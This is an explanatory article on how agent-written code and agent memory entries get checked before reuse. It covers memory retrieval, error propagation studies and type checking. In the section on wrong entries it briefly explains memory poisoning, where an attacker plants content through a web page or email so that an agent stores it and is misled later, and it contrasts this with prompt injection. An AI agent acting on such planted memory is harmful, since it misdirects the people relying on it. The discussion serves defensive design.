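# Checking Agent-Written Code and Memory Before They Are Reused

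## What agents leave behind and what it means to check it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as editing files and running commands, over many steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The model reads a task, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call, until it finishes or stops without finishing. Most of the text this produces is lost afterwards, but the agent leaves behind code in a repository (the folder that holds a software project and its history of changes) and notes, records or procedures in a memory that later sessions read.

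Later work builds on the code and notes that agents leave behind. A developer might call a function that an agent wrote last week, or the agent might follow a note from last month. If the function is faulty or the note is false, the later work inherits the error. A check is any procedure that accepts, rejects or holds back an output before it is reused.

### What ends with the session and what outlives it

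A language model retains nothing between calls. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) calls this being "stateless". Anything that should influence the next step has to be in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at one time. This includes instructions, the conversation so far, opened files and tool output. When the window is nearly full, some agent programs compact it by having the model summarise the history, then resume work from the summary. The window's contents are lost when the session ends.

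Three kinds of material remain after an agent's session ends: repository files, instruction files and persistent memory. Repository files remain just as they would if a person had written them. Instruction files are where people describe how a project works and how an agent should behave in it. Persistent memory is text or records that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones.

Claude Code, a coding agent, has all of these. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session starts with an empty context window. The program then loads the project's main instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (whichever comes first) of an index to the agent's own notes. Longer notes sit in separate files that the agent opens when needed. The notes stay on disk until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. Copilot Memory, GitHub's equivalent, shares facts about a repository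 with everyone who uses the feature there, and deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days.

Software teams commonly review and test changes to a repository before accepting them, but they have no such custom for agent memory. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* reserves local memory files for personal preferences, temporary context and project knowledge that the team has not yet reviewed. Developers should verify a note against the repository's code and configuration before turning it into shared documentation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent systems typically store what the model decides to store without any validation step.

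### Three kinds of memory entry

A memory entry is a single stored item. Researchers use several names for the same three kinds of entry. The examples below are based on one in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), where an agent handles returns for a shop.

| Kind of entry | Names in the literature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | semantic or factual memory | Customers who received damaged items within 7 days can have an express replacement |
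| Record of a past task | episodic or experience memory | One return request and how the agent dealt with it |
| Procedure, also called a skill | procedural memory | A script for processing a return |

Agents often derive one kind of entry from another. After hundreds of returns, the agent may condense its records into the seven-day rule, even if nobody at the shop ever stated that rule. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes this step as fragile and hard to validate, since it usually relies on the developer's rules or on a model's periodic summaries.

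Agents can produce a large volume of material to check. In *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a traffic simulator for about 80 hours and kept a record of every attempt, including failures. From these records it built 150 skills and 153 pages of knowledge. That is roughly one skill or page every sixteen minutes, and a human reviewer would struggle to read them all carefully at that pace.

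A bad procedure directly controls what an agent does, rather than just misinforming its reasoning as a false fact would. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* describes writing to procedural memory as "significantly riskier" than writing facts or records, because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

### Write, store, retrieve, act

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) uses three formulas to describe how a system creates and uses memory. The system turns the history of interactions H into a memory M = I(H). For a new query q, it retrieves relevant entries C = R(q, M). The model then produces an answer G(q, C), which for an agent is often an action.

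One example note in Anthropic's documentation states that the API tests require a local instance of Redis, a database server. An agent might write this note because the user asked for it. In other systems, the trigger can be a standing instruction to save useful information, a compaction, or the end of a task that looks repeatable. The system stores the note and may merge it with older ones or try to resolve conflicts between them, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls memory evolution. Weeks later, someone asks for a fix to a failing test, the system retrieves the note, and the agent starts Redis first. The agent may then write another note based on what happens, so a mistake in one note can spread to tasks far removed from the one where it began.

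A memory system can lose information as early as the writing step, and retrieval cannot recover it later. In a study by He and colleagues, human annotators compared 500 sampled passages of raw history with the entries that various memory systems had made from them. MemoryOS preserved 98.4% of the passages in full. Memory-R2, which uses a trained model to select what to store, preserved 72.6% in full and had no entry for 6.6%.

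Retrieval itself usually works by similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common score for a query q and an entry e is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

The system returns the k entries with the highest scores, even when none of them fits well. Hu and colleagues call matching by meaning the default in most agent memory frameworks. All eleven memory systems that He and colleagues compared rank entries by embedding similarity, by shared words or with a reranker (another model that scores relevance). Several also add keyword filters or follow links between entries.

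The formula has no term for whether an entry is true or where it came from. A note that the tests need Redis and a note that they need no database are about the same thing, so both tend to score well for the same query. *FluctlightDB* (2026), a proposal for a database built around agent memory, warns that the nearest match may be "an unverified rumor". Some systems also weigh how recent or important an entry is, but neither shows whether it is true. Searches for procedures have the same weakness. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system in which a group of agents shares skills, the search matches a description of when to use a skill and ignores the code, so a skill that doesn't work as described ranks as high as one that does.

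Copilot Memory is an exception. According to GitHub's documentation, each fact about a repository has citations to the code that supports it, and Copilot checks those citations against the current branch before using the fact.

### Wrong entries, honest and planted

A wrong entry is a memory entry that is false, outdated or misleading, whatever the cause. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The ExpeL method distilled earlier runs into rules, one of which was that a lamp task is over once the object sits beside the lit lamp. The run that produced this rule contradicts it. An agent that could solve the task without any memory followed the rule and failed.

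Such errors occur because a run contains many actions but has only one label, success or failure. The model that writes the lesson must therefore guess which action made the difference and under what conditions the lesson holds.

To see how much damage this does, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures across five memory methods, all on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They had a language model judge the cause of each failure. In 70 cases, the agent followed a wrong item. In 114, the item was sound, but the agent applied it outside its scope, misused it or overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171. If those verdicts are right, a perfect filter for wrong entries would have addressed about a fifth of the failures. Such a filter would be useful, but an agent could still fail by misapplying correct entries.

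A poisoned entry is a wrong entry that someone planted on purpose. The attacker gets an agent to store content that will misdirect its later behaviour, for instance through a web page or an email that the agent reads. Dash and colleagues contrast this attack, called memory poisoning, with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. An attacker using prompt injection must get the instructions in front of the model every time, but needs only one successful write to poison its memory.

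Planted and accidental errors look alike in the memory store, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists poisoning beside staleness, over-generalisation and invented content among the risks of any retrieved memory. The cause still matters when designing checks, because comparing the lamp rule with its source exposes the error, but the same check may confirm a planted claim if the attacker wrote the source.

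### The vocabulary of checks

A two-line Python function is enough to illustrate the main terms:

```python
def mean(values: list[float]) -> float:
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

A type checker verifies, without running the code, that it uses each value only in ways the value's declared type allows. It would reject `mean("2, 4")`, because `mean` expects a list of numbers and `"2, 4"` is text. A linter searches the code for forbidden or suspicious patterns, also without running it, and might flag a variable that is set but never used. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and check that it behaves as their author expects, for example that `mean([2, 4])` returns 3.

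A false accept is a bad output that passes a check. If callers may send an empty list, the function above is a bad output, because it will divide by zero and crash. A test suite that never tries an empty list will still pass it. A false reject is a good output that fails a check. A test that demands exactly 0.15 from `mean([0.1, 0.2])` would reject this function over a rounding difference in the seventeenth decimal place. The false accept rate is the share of bad outputs that pass, and the false reject rate is the share of good outputs that fail. Either rate means little without the other, because a check that rejects everything has a false accept rate of zero.

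A gate is a check that code must pass before it joins the project's main version, or that an entry must pass before it enters the store. A written instruction to the agent is not a gate. Anthropic's documentation gives "Run `npm test` before committing" as an example of a well-phrased line for an instruction file, but warns that the model treats such files as context and may not follow them strictly. For anything that must happen, it recommends a hook, a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides. Quarantine is a milder alternative to rejection, in which the system keeps an entry but prevents later tasks from using it until something has checked it.

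### Why code and memory need different checks

Running code makes it possible to test part of its correctness automatically. *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system that revises the program behind an agent's memory and puts each revision through a series of checks, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The source must parse as Python and import only permitted modules. Its functions must have the required inputs and outputs. Then a short trial with made-up data builds a memory, indexes one session with content and one without, and runs a query, which must return text of acceptable length. None of these checks requires a call to the language model that performs the tasks. They catch programs that break but don't test whether a program that runs will remember anything useful.

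A note can't be run like code, and the Redis note and its exact opposite are equally grammatical. A checker therefore has to compare the note with something outside it. It can look at the note's source, such as the configuration file or the log of the session that produced it. It can test the claim directly by stopping Redis and running the tests. Or it can wait and see how tasks turn out when the agent relies on the note.

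Each of these checks has a weakness. The source may be wrong or missing. Trying out a claim requires someone to devise a test, which isn't possible for many entries. For example, the only way to check a note that the user prefers short summaries is to ask the user or watch their reactions. Later results arrive after the agent has acted, and they are noisy. In the sample that Lee and colleagues studied, almost half of the failures with memory had no visible connection to any entry, so a failed task is weak evidence against the entries the agent read beforehand.

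Code and memory also differ in when a team finds errors. A team can rerun its test suite after every change to the code to learn whether an old function still works. But a stored fact can go out of date without any error message unless the system re-checks it, as Copilot Memory does with its citations.

Procedures stored in memory fall between observations and code. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares what can be verified about the different things an agent reuses. It lists relevance and recency for a stored observation, and safety and a correct outcome for a skill, which is closer to what one checks in software. But a skill is often part text and part program. In SimSkill, each skill is a folder with written instructions and, optionally, scripts. Tests can run the scripts, but the instructions have an effect only when a model interprets them, so testing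 them means giving an agent a task and judging the outcome.

Systems vary in how much they use that opportunity. The creation tool in *OpenKAGE* mechanically rejects a skill whose declared name does not match its code. A model judges whether the code achieved its purpose, and no independent test repeats that judgement. A skill that combines several successful fragments enters the library without having run as a whole. *Learning by Doing* (2026) presents a stricter design, Zep Agent Skills, which builds skills only from strongly verified successes and admits them through further checks. These skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points on three benchmarks, although a small number of tasks were lost.

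Jiang and colleagues cite results from SkillsBench, a benchmark for skills, in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3. The two groups differ in who wrote the skills as well as in how much they were checked, so the gap does not measure the effect of checking alone. But it is evidence against assuming that storing self-written procedures can only help.

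## How one wrong entry spreads to later tasks

A wrong entry can cause errors well beyond the first task that reads it. Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions about patient records by writing database code, and saves each question with its code. Someone asks how many patients received a certain drug last year, and the agent filters by date of admission instead of date of prescription. The code runs and returns a plausible number. A week later, someone asks the same about another drug. The agent retrieves the old entry because the two questions are nearly identical, changes the drug's name and keeps the wrong date. It then saves this as a second entry with the same mistake, and will probably retrieve both for the next question of this kind.

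An honest mistake is enough to start this loop. An attacker could also exploit it, for instance by planting a step that a self-improving skill then reinforces.

### What happens when an agent stores everything

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured the loop in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records. It worked through 2,392 questions and retrieved four past records for each.
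- AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds. It handled 2,000 driving scenes with one record each, and a path counted as a success if it stayed close enough to a reference path.
- CIC-IoT Agent names the type of attack in a sample of network traffic. It classified 1,200 samples with three records each.

Each record contained a past task and the agent's output, and it went into the prompt as an example to imitate. Each agent began with 100 or 180 records, and Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding more. The first added none, and the second added every result. The third added a result only if a language model judged it good, which for EHRAgent just meant that the agent considered its own task finished. The fourth compared each result with the right answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

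| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent: accuracy (final records) | AgentDriver: success rate (final records) | CIC-IoT Agent: accuracy (final records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Language-model filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Right-answer filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

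EHRAgent and AgentDriver performed worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing. For CIC-IoT Agent, the difference was three samples out of 1,200, which is negligible. The right-answer filter did best for all three agents. EHRAgent was three times as accurate with this filter as with the store-everything rule, and it stored fewer than half as many records.

The language-model filter nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy compared with fixed memory, but AgentDriver did worse with the filter than with no new records. The instructions for AgentDriver's judge may explain the agent's worse result. The judge had to check only whether a path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions, so a path far from the reference could still pass.

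Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version under the same title. Ida (2026) lists its new figures in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, slides for a Japanese reading group. CIC-IoT Agent scored 71.50% with fixed memory and 59.90% when it stored everything, whereas the two had tied in the earlier version. The other two agents' scores changed little.

The revision also adds RegAgent, a synthetic agent that predicts the output of a hidden linear function. A prediction counts as correct if it is off by at most 1.0. Because the true output can be computed, the experimenters could set the largest error allowed in a stored record. RegAgent scored 67.53% with fixed memory and 55.48% when it stored everything. Filters that allowed errors of up to 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 gave 63.18%, 65.78% and 67.35%. Only the filter with a limit of 1.0 beat fixed memory, at 70.95%. So a filter can remove many bad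 records and still leave the agent less accurate than if it had stored no new records.

A better judge helps. AgentDriver reached 47.37% with a language-model judge trained on 300 labelled examples. With two untrained judges it reached 36.92% and 40.01%, both below its result with fixed memory.

### Copying and error propagation

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles the one in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the record's output. For EHRAgent, they measured code similarity with a plagiarism detector. In all three agents, output similarity rose with input similarity. The similarity figures are running averages over thousands of tasks, so they show a trend rather than how often an agent copies on any one task.

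Memory helps an agent only because the agent imitates its past records, a tendency called experience-following. This tendency also makes a larger store more dangerous when it contains errors, because the agent finds closer matches as records accumulate and imitates close matches more faithfully.

To isolate the effect of wrong records, Xiong and colleagues ran an error-free version of AgentDriver. For each task, the agent received the same retrieved examples as before, but with the reference path in place of the path the agent had produced. Any difference between the two runs therefore comes from the quality of the examples rather than from which ones were retrieved. A gap appeared immediately under every rule. It kept widening when the agent stored everything or used the language-model filter, as one would expect if earlier errors were causing later ones. Xiong and colleagues call this error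 propagation.

With the right-answer filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own records worked slightly better than the reference paths. Ida suggests that this is because the reference paths come from human drivers and may not be the best ones. RegAgent, whose true answers are exact, never outperformed its error-free version.

In another test, the experimenters added random noise to AgentDriver's initial records and prevented it from storing new ones. Performance fell sharply within 500 tasks. Bad records can therefore do harm even if the agent adds no copies of them.

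### How often a task meets a wrong entry

Suppose 5% of entries are wrong and the agent retrieves four for each task. The chance that all four are sound is 0.95^4, or about 81%. The chance of meeting at least one wrong entry is then

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.185,

or about 19%. For a wrong share p and k retrieved entries, the general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The calculation assumes independence: each retrieved entry has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the task and the other three entries are. Similarity search violates this assumption because it returns entries that resemble one another, and copies of an error resemble the original. If all the wrong entries concern a tenth of the topics, and half of the entries on those topics are wrong, a task on one of those topics retrieves at least one wrong entry with probability 1 − 0.5^4, about 94%. A task on any other topic retrieves none. If tasks are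 spread evenly over topics, the overall rate drops to about 9%, but the bad topics are nearly unusable, which an average error rate for the whole store would not show.

A wrong entry spreads only if the agent copies its error. Let p be the share of stored records that are wrong, and c the chance that an agent repeats an error when it retrieves one. If the agent retrieves four records per task and the system stores every result, about 4cp of the new records inherit a mistake when p is small. With c at one half and p at 5%, the exact figure is 9%, nearly twice the share already in the store, not counting the agent's new mistakes. If c is below one quarter, the share of new records that inherit a mistake is smaller than p, so copying alone can't raise the share of wrong records in the store. Retrieving fewer records also lowers the risk, but it gives the agent fewer good examples.

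### Deleting records that keep failing

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deletion. The simplest, periodical deletion, removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. For EHRAgent, it removed any record not retrieved in 200 tasks. This shrank the stores by more than half and usually lowered performance by less than two percentage points, so most stored records contributed little to performance.

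History-based deletion uses the results of later tasks. The system deletes a record if

f > n and (1/f) · Σ Φ(m) ≤ β,

where f is the number of tasks that have retrieved the record, Φ(m) is the score of the m-th such task, and the sum runs over all f of them. The minimum n prevents deletion after one or two unlucky tasks, and β is the lowest tolerable average. For EHRAgent with the right-answer evaluator, n was 5 and β was 0.7. A record used in six tasks, three of them correct, has an average of 0.5 and would go.

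The same evaluator served for both adding and deleting, and its quality decided whether deletion helped:

| Agent | Right-answer evaluator: no deletion → history-based | Language-model evaluator: no deletion → history-based |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 38.89% → 42.65% | 31.35% → 32.04% |
| AgentDriver | 50.94% → 51.81% | 37.04% → 34.02% |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 63.33% → 67.67% | 60.67% → 53.08% |

CIC-IoT Agent lost more than seven points even though its store ended slightly larger with history-based deletion (1,115 records) than without it (1,083). A shortage of records therefore doesn't explain the loss, and the evaluator must have kept the wrong ones. A noisy evaluator errs here both by admitting bad records and by deleting good ones.

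Combining both deletion rules gave the smallest stores, and EHRAgent reached 42.88% with 248 records. Ida describes the combination as deleting a record that meets either condition, which fits these results. The printed formula instead multiplies the two conditions, so it would delete a record only if it met both, and the stores would be larger than with either rule alone.

History-based deletion can also catch records that closely match new tasks but are poor guides to solving them, which a check at the time of writing would miss. Xiong and colleagues call this problem misaligned experience replay. The first version of their paper described these as records whose inputs resembled the new task while the outputs did not. The 2026 abstract describes them as seemingly correct executions that offer "limited or even misleading value as experiences". An answer can be right for its own task and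 still be a bad example for the next one. This becomes clear only in later tasks, and Xiong and colleagues point out that the results of those tasks serve as ready-made quality labels for the records.

Those labels are imprecise, though, because EHRAgent retrieves four records at a time and the formula gives all four the same score. A sound record that often appears beside a bad one is therefore partly blamed for the bad one's errors. The rule is also slow, because a record must influence more than n tasks before the system can delete it. If the filter for new records is weak, each of those tasks may already have stored a copy of the error.

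### When ordinary runs stay clean

Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the same damage with a stronger model and mostly did not find it. The agent ran on gpt-5-mini in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, and kept a summary of every attempt, including failures. Over 100 tasks, it solved an average of 97.5 with an unlimited store and 86 without memory. Over 200 tasks, the counts were 192 and 182. These runs produced no natural pollution to clean up, and TraceRetain, Reddy's system for deleting low-value records, did no better than the unlimited store, although it needed fewer records.

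Reddy then added three fake records to the store after each real one. Each fake record paired the real record's task description with a failed attempt, so 75% of the store was noise. With an unlimited store, the share of retrieved records that were both successful and relevant fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. With a store that kept only the 50 newest records, it fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. With one version of TraceRetain, which counts failure and redundancy against a record, the share stayed at about 17%.

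Records retrieved from the unlimited store were more similar to the query (0.87 on average) than those retrieved under the other rules, because a failed attempt at the same task is a near-perfect match. The polluted store made retrieval much worse but lowered the final results only a little. The agent still solved 95 of 100 tasks with it, compared with 88 without memory. Reddy also notes that the artificial noise suited TraceRetain's scoring, so TraceRetain may not remain as stable with other kinds of error.

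The difference in how many wrong records each agent produced may help explain why the two studies disagree. When EHRAgent stored everything, it got only 13% of its questions right, so about 87% of the records it added were wrong. Reddy's agent failed only 2 or 3 tasks in 100. It also stored the outcome with each attempt, which may have helped it treat failures as warnings. Storing everything is riskiest for an agent that is often wrong and cannot detect its errors, while an agent that is nearly always right can probably do so for a while without much harm.

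### Newer models and rewritten lessons

Xiong and colleagues repeated part of their AgentDriver experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw the same trends. Those runs compared fixed memory with the right-answer filter, so they confirm that good records help but do not retest whether storing everything hurts.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a different kind of memory, in which a model repeatedly rewrites its experience into general lessons. The clearest case uses 19 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI collection, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model received the correct solutions and updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved all 19. The rewriting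 itself must have introduced the errors, because the solutions the model received were correct.

The pattern also held when a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and had dropped to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended at 18%, ten points below its score without memory.

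Zhang and colleagues then tested changes to the update process. With ordinary rewriting, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%. When it could only append new lessons without editing old ones, it scored 50.0%. When it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing new ones, it scored 70.0%. With raw records and no lessons, it scored 76.6%. The largest gain in this sequence came from hiding the earlier lessons, although Zhang and colleagues name in-place rewriting as the most damaging step. The size of that gain suggests that faulty lessons affect the ones written after them, even when the model doesn't edit the old text.

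Raw records gave good results in this comparison, where they held correct solutions, but did damage in the EHRAgent experiment, where the store was full of the agent's own wrong answers. Keeping the original record preserves evidence, but the record is safe to imitate only if it was correct.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can survive the deletion of its source, which it calls error reproduction. A faulty rule influences what the agent does, the system saves a record of that run, and the agent later derives a new rule from the record. The new rule may contain the same error even after the old rule is deleted. Deleting a wrong entry is therefore not enough if the system keeps records of the runs it influenced.

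Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records of past runs but discarding each lesson after the task it was written for. Discarding lessons did better than storing them in all four settings where they compared the two. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld was 54.7% when lessons were discarded and 26.7% when they were stored. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. These results support discarding lessons, but they are weaker evidence that errors spread from old lessons to new ones, since stored lessons can also hurt simply by being wrong or irrelevant. Wang and colleagues also report associations between flagged old lessons and flagged new ones, but caution that these do not establish cause.

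### Coding agents

Studies disagree on whether memory helps agents that work on software repositories on average. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that a shared pool of memories from different kinds of coding task raised average scores on six benchmarks by 3.7%. In *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?*, memory raised accuracy on code tasks from 39% to between 54% and 61%, and the largest gains came from adapting how the system manages its store. However, *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the VibeMemBench benchmark, in which 11 of 12 pairings of a coding agent with a memory system did no better than the agent with memory switched off. *REM* (2026) found that the same memories helped agents of middling ability but lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several points, although that comparison uses one run of each model per condition.

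Averages like these can conceal damage, because memory may help on some tasks and hurt on others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *MemDev-Bench*. They had Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solve older tasks from real repositories in chronological order while a memory system stored notes, and then gave it a newer task from the same repository. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, the memory system A-Mem raised the success rate from 35.3% to 40.4% when the history contained only related work. It helped on 11.4% and hurt on 6.3%. With unrelated tasks mixed into the history, it helped on 10.4% and hurt on 7.6%. These shifts are small compared with the variation between runs, but they saw the same tendency across systems. They traced the harm mainly to agents that reused a memory without checking whether it applied to the new task.

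Some failures that seem to be caused by memory are due to chance. Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory on tasks it had solved in most earlier attempts, and it failed 9.7% of the time. Blaming memory whenever an agent fails a task it used to solve therefore overstates the problem. Measuring the damage requires repeated runs with and without memory.

Neither MemDev-Bench nor *REM* tests whether a mistake caused by a misleading memory goes on to mislead another task. In MemDev-Bench, each new task read a frozen store and wrote nothing back, and in *REM*, agents drew on a fixed pool of past runs. Both can show only that a memory misleads the next task. The closest measurement of further spread in code still comes from EHRAgent, which writes short database queries rather than changes to a shared repository.

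## Checking code without running it, with type checkers and linters

A static check examines source code without running it. It can find simple faults, such as an undeclared name or a missing value that the code does not handle. Static checks need no test data, and most are quick enough for an agent to repeat after every edit. The hospital agent's query would pass every check in this section, because the code is valid even though the date is wrong.

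| Check | What goes in | What it reports | Agent errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text of a file | Where the text stops being valid code | Unclosed brackets, half-finished edits | Anything grammatical |
| Type checking | The source files and the type declarations of the packages they use | Values used in ways their types forbid | Undeclared names, wrong arguments, unguarded missing values | Wrong values of the right type |
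| Linting | Parsed code and a list of rules | Each place that breaks a rule | Unused variables, breaches of project conventions | Faults for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Security analysis | Parsed code and descriptions of dangerous operations | Paths that may lead to a dangerous operation | Use of null pointers, user input inside a database command | Missing permission checks |
| Package check | The names of imported packages | Names that are unknown or that nobody has approved | Invented packages | Malicious code in an approved package |

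Parsing comes first because the other checks can do little with a file that doesn't parse. In languages such as Rust and Java, the compiler both parses the code and checks its types. The package check is last in the table, but it needs to happen before anyone installs a new package, because installing a package can run its code.

### A missing customer and a wrong sort order

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns a customer's three largest orders. It writes this in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

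```typescript
type Customer = { id: string; orders: number[] };

function topOrders(customers: Customer[], id: string): number[] {
  const customer = customers.find(c => c.id === id);
  return [...customer.orders].sort((a, b) => a - b).slice(0, 3);
}
```

The `find` call returns the matching customer, or `undefined` if there is none. With strict null checking on, the type checker reports that `customer` is possibly `undefined` in the last line of the function. The agent can fix this by adding `if (!customer) return [];` above that line.

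Now the types fit and the checker accepts the function. But `a - b` sorts from smallest to largest, so the function returns the three smallest orders instead of the three largest. The correct version, `b - a`, also produces a list of numbers, so type checking can't distinguish the two. Someone has to run the function on known orders to see the mistake.

The fix uses an empty list for an unknown customer, which makes them look like a customer who has never ordered anything. The type checker can't assess whether that is acceptable.

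### What the 94% figure covers

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote TypeScript for short programming exercises. On average, 94% of the compilation errors came from failed type checks and 6% from syntax. The type-check category is broad and includes undeclared names and functions that might not return a value. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* cites the 94% figure.

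GitHub then asks readers to imagine that "94% of your failures went away", which the study does not support. The percentage covers only programs that failed to compile. On the HumanEval exercises, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 636 programs from scratch. About 130 failed the tests, including 17 that did not compile, so fixing every compilation error would have prevented at most 13% of the failures. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the share was about 23%.

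Mündler and colleagues also tried to prevent type errors as the model wrote. A language model produces code one token (a short piece of text) at a time. In type-constrained decoding, a checker tests whether the unfinished program could still become well-typed with each proposed token added. If it couldn't, the system sets that token's probability to zero and draws another.

In one exercise, CodeLlama 34B was about to pass a number to `parseInt`, a function that accepts only text. The checker searched for operations that turn a number into text, found `.toString()`, and let the model continue with it. The model then completed the program correctly.

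When models wrote programs from scratch, this method reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, a second set of exercises. Preventing only syntax errors would have reduced them by 9% and 5%. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5%, or by 37% when the task was to repair code that did not compile. Generation took 39% to 52% longer. The method cannot be used with many commercial models because it needs access to the model's token probabilities, and someone has to build a suitable checker for each language.

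### Faulty programs in four languages

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a larger study, shows how the errors differ between languages. It analysed 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems. Of these, 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 failed while running. A language model sorted the errors into categories, and its labels exactly matched human labels in 81% to 91% of a manually checked sample. The table gives the main categories for programs written without step-by-step prompting.

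| Error | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of compilation errors* | | | | |
| Missing import | 35.5% | 56.6% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Incompatible types | 21.9% | 20.3% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Breach of Rust's ownership rules | – | – | – | 16.7% |
| *Share of runtime errors* | | | | |
| Access outside a list or array | 51.1% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Number too large for its type | 4.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 44.0% |

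In debug mode, Rust stops the program when a number grows too large for its type. C, C++ and Java normally continue with a wrong value, so most such errors in those languages were not counted. The 44% in the last row therefore does not mean that models do arithmetic worse in Rust.

The models also got up to two more attempts after seeing their errors, but the programs that then compiled were usually still wrong. For missing imports, the compiler error disappeared in about 80% of cases, but only 12.4% of the programs then passed all their tests. For incompatible types, the figures were about 66% and 7.8%.

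Most of the seven models are small or old by now, and error counts differ widely between models. The newest, gpt-oss:120b, made 102 compilation errors in C++, while Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486. Nogueira and colleagues also left out programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, so their percentages measure how common each kind of visible error is, not what share of all faults a compiler would catch.

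### Compiler errors while the model is still writing

Coding agents usually run the compiler after finishing a file. By then, the model may have written dozens of lines that depend on an early mistake. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) checks Rust code while the model is still writing it.

An ordinary compiler rejects an unfinished program even if the code so far is correct. The system therefore makes a temporary copy of the partial code, closes the open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and sends the copy to the standard Rust compiler. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the system stops the model and restarts it with the partial code and the error message in its prompt. Unlike type-constrained decoding, this works with models available only through a provider's interface.

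One study tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, on two difficult tasks: translating C libraries into Rust, and writing small programs that use recently changed library functions. Without compiler feedback, 65.9% of outputs failed to compile on average. Most of the improvement came from giving feedback after each finished output, which reduced failures to 20.7%. Adding feedback during generation reduced them further, to 13.1%.

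In the median case, the system reported an error 3 lines after its source, compared with 89 lines when the compiler waited for the whole file. Earlier feedback also gave the models fewer error messages to sort through, with an average of 5.5 per report instead of 13.8.

The effect on correctness varied by model. Kimi K2.7 Code passed the tests on 53.9% of translations with the earlier feedback, up from 39.9% with feedback only at the end. Opus 4.8 went from 61.0% to 62.3%. With the earlier feedback, only 2.6% of Opus 4.8's translations failed to compile, so about 35% compiled but failed the tests.

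*LACUNA* (2026) applies type checking to code that an agent writes while a program is running. The program declares the type of value it needs, and the model writes Scala code to produce it. The compiler checks that code against the declared type before the program runs it.

### Linters and security analysers

Linters are well suited to checking project conventions, which agents often miss. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes these mistakes to training on many codebases with conflicting conventions, and recommends connecting agents to linters so that they can correct their code before submitting it. A linter can enforce a convention only if it exists as a rule, so a team that always handles refunds in one module must write that rule itself.

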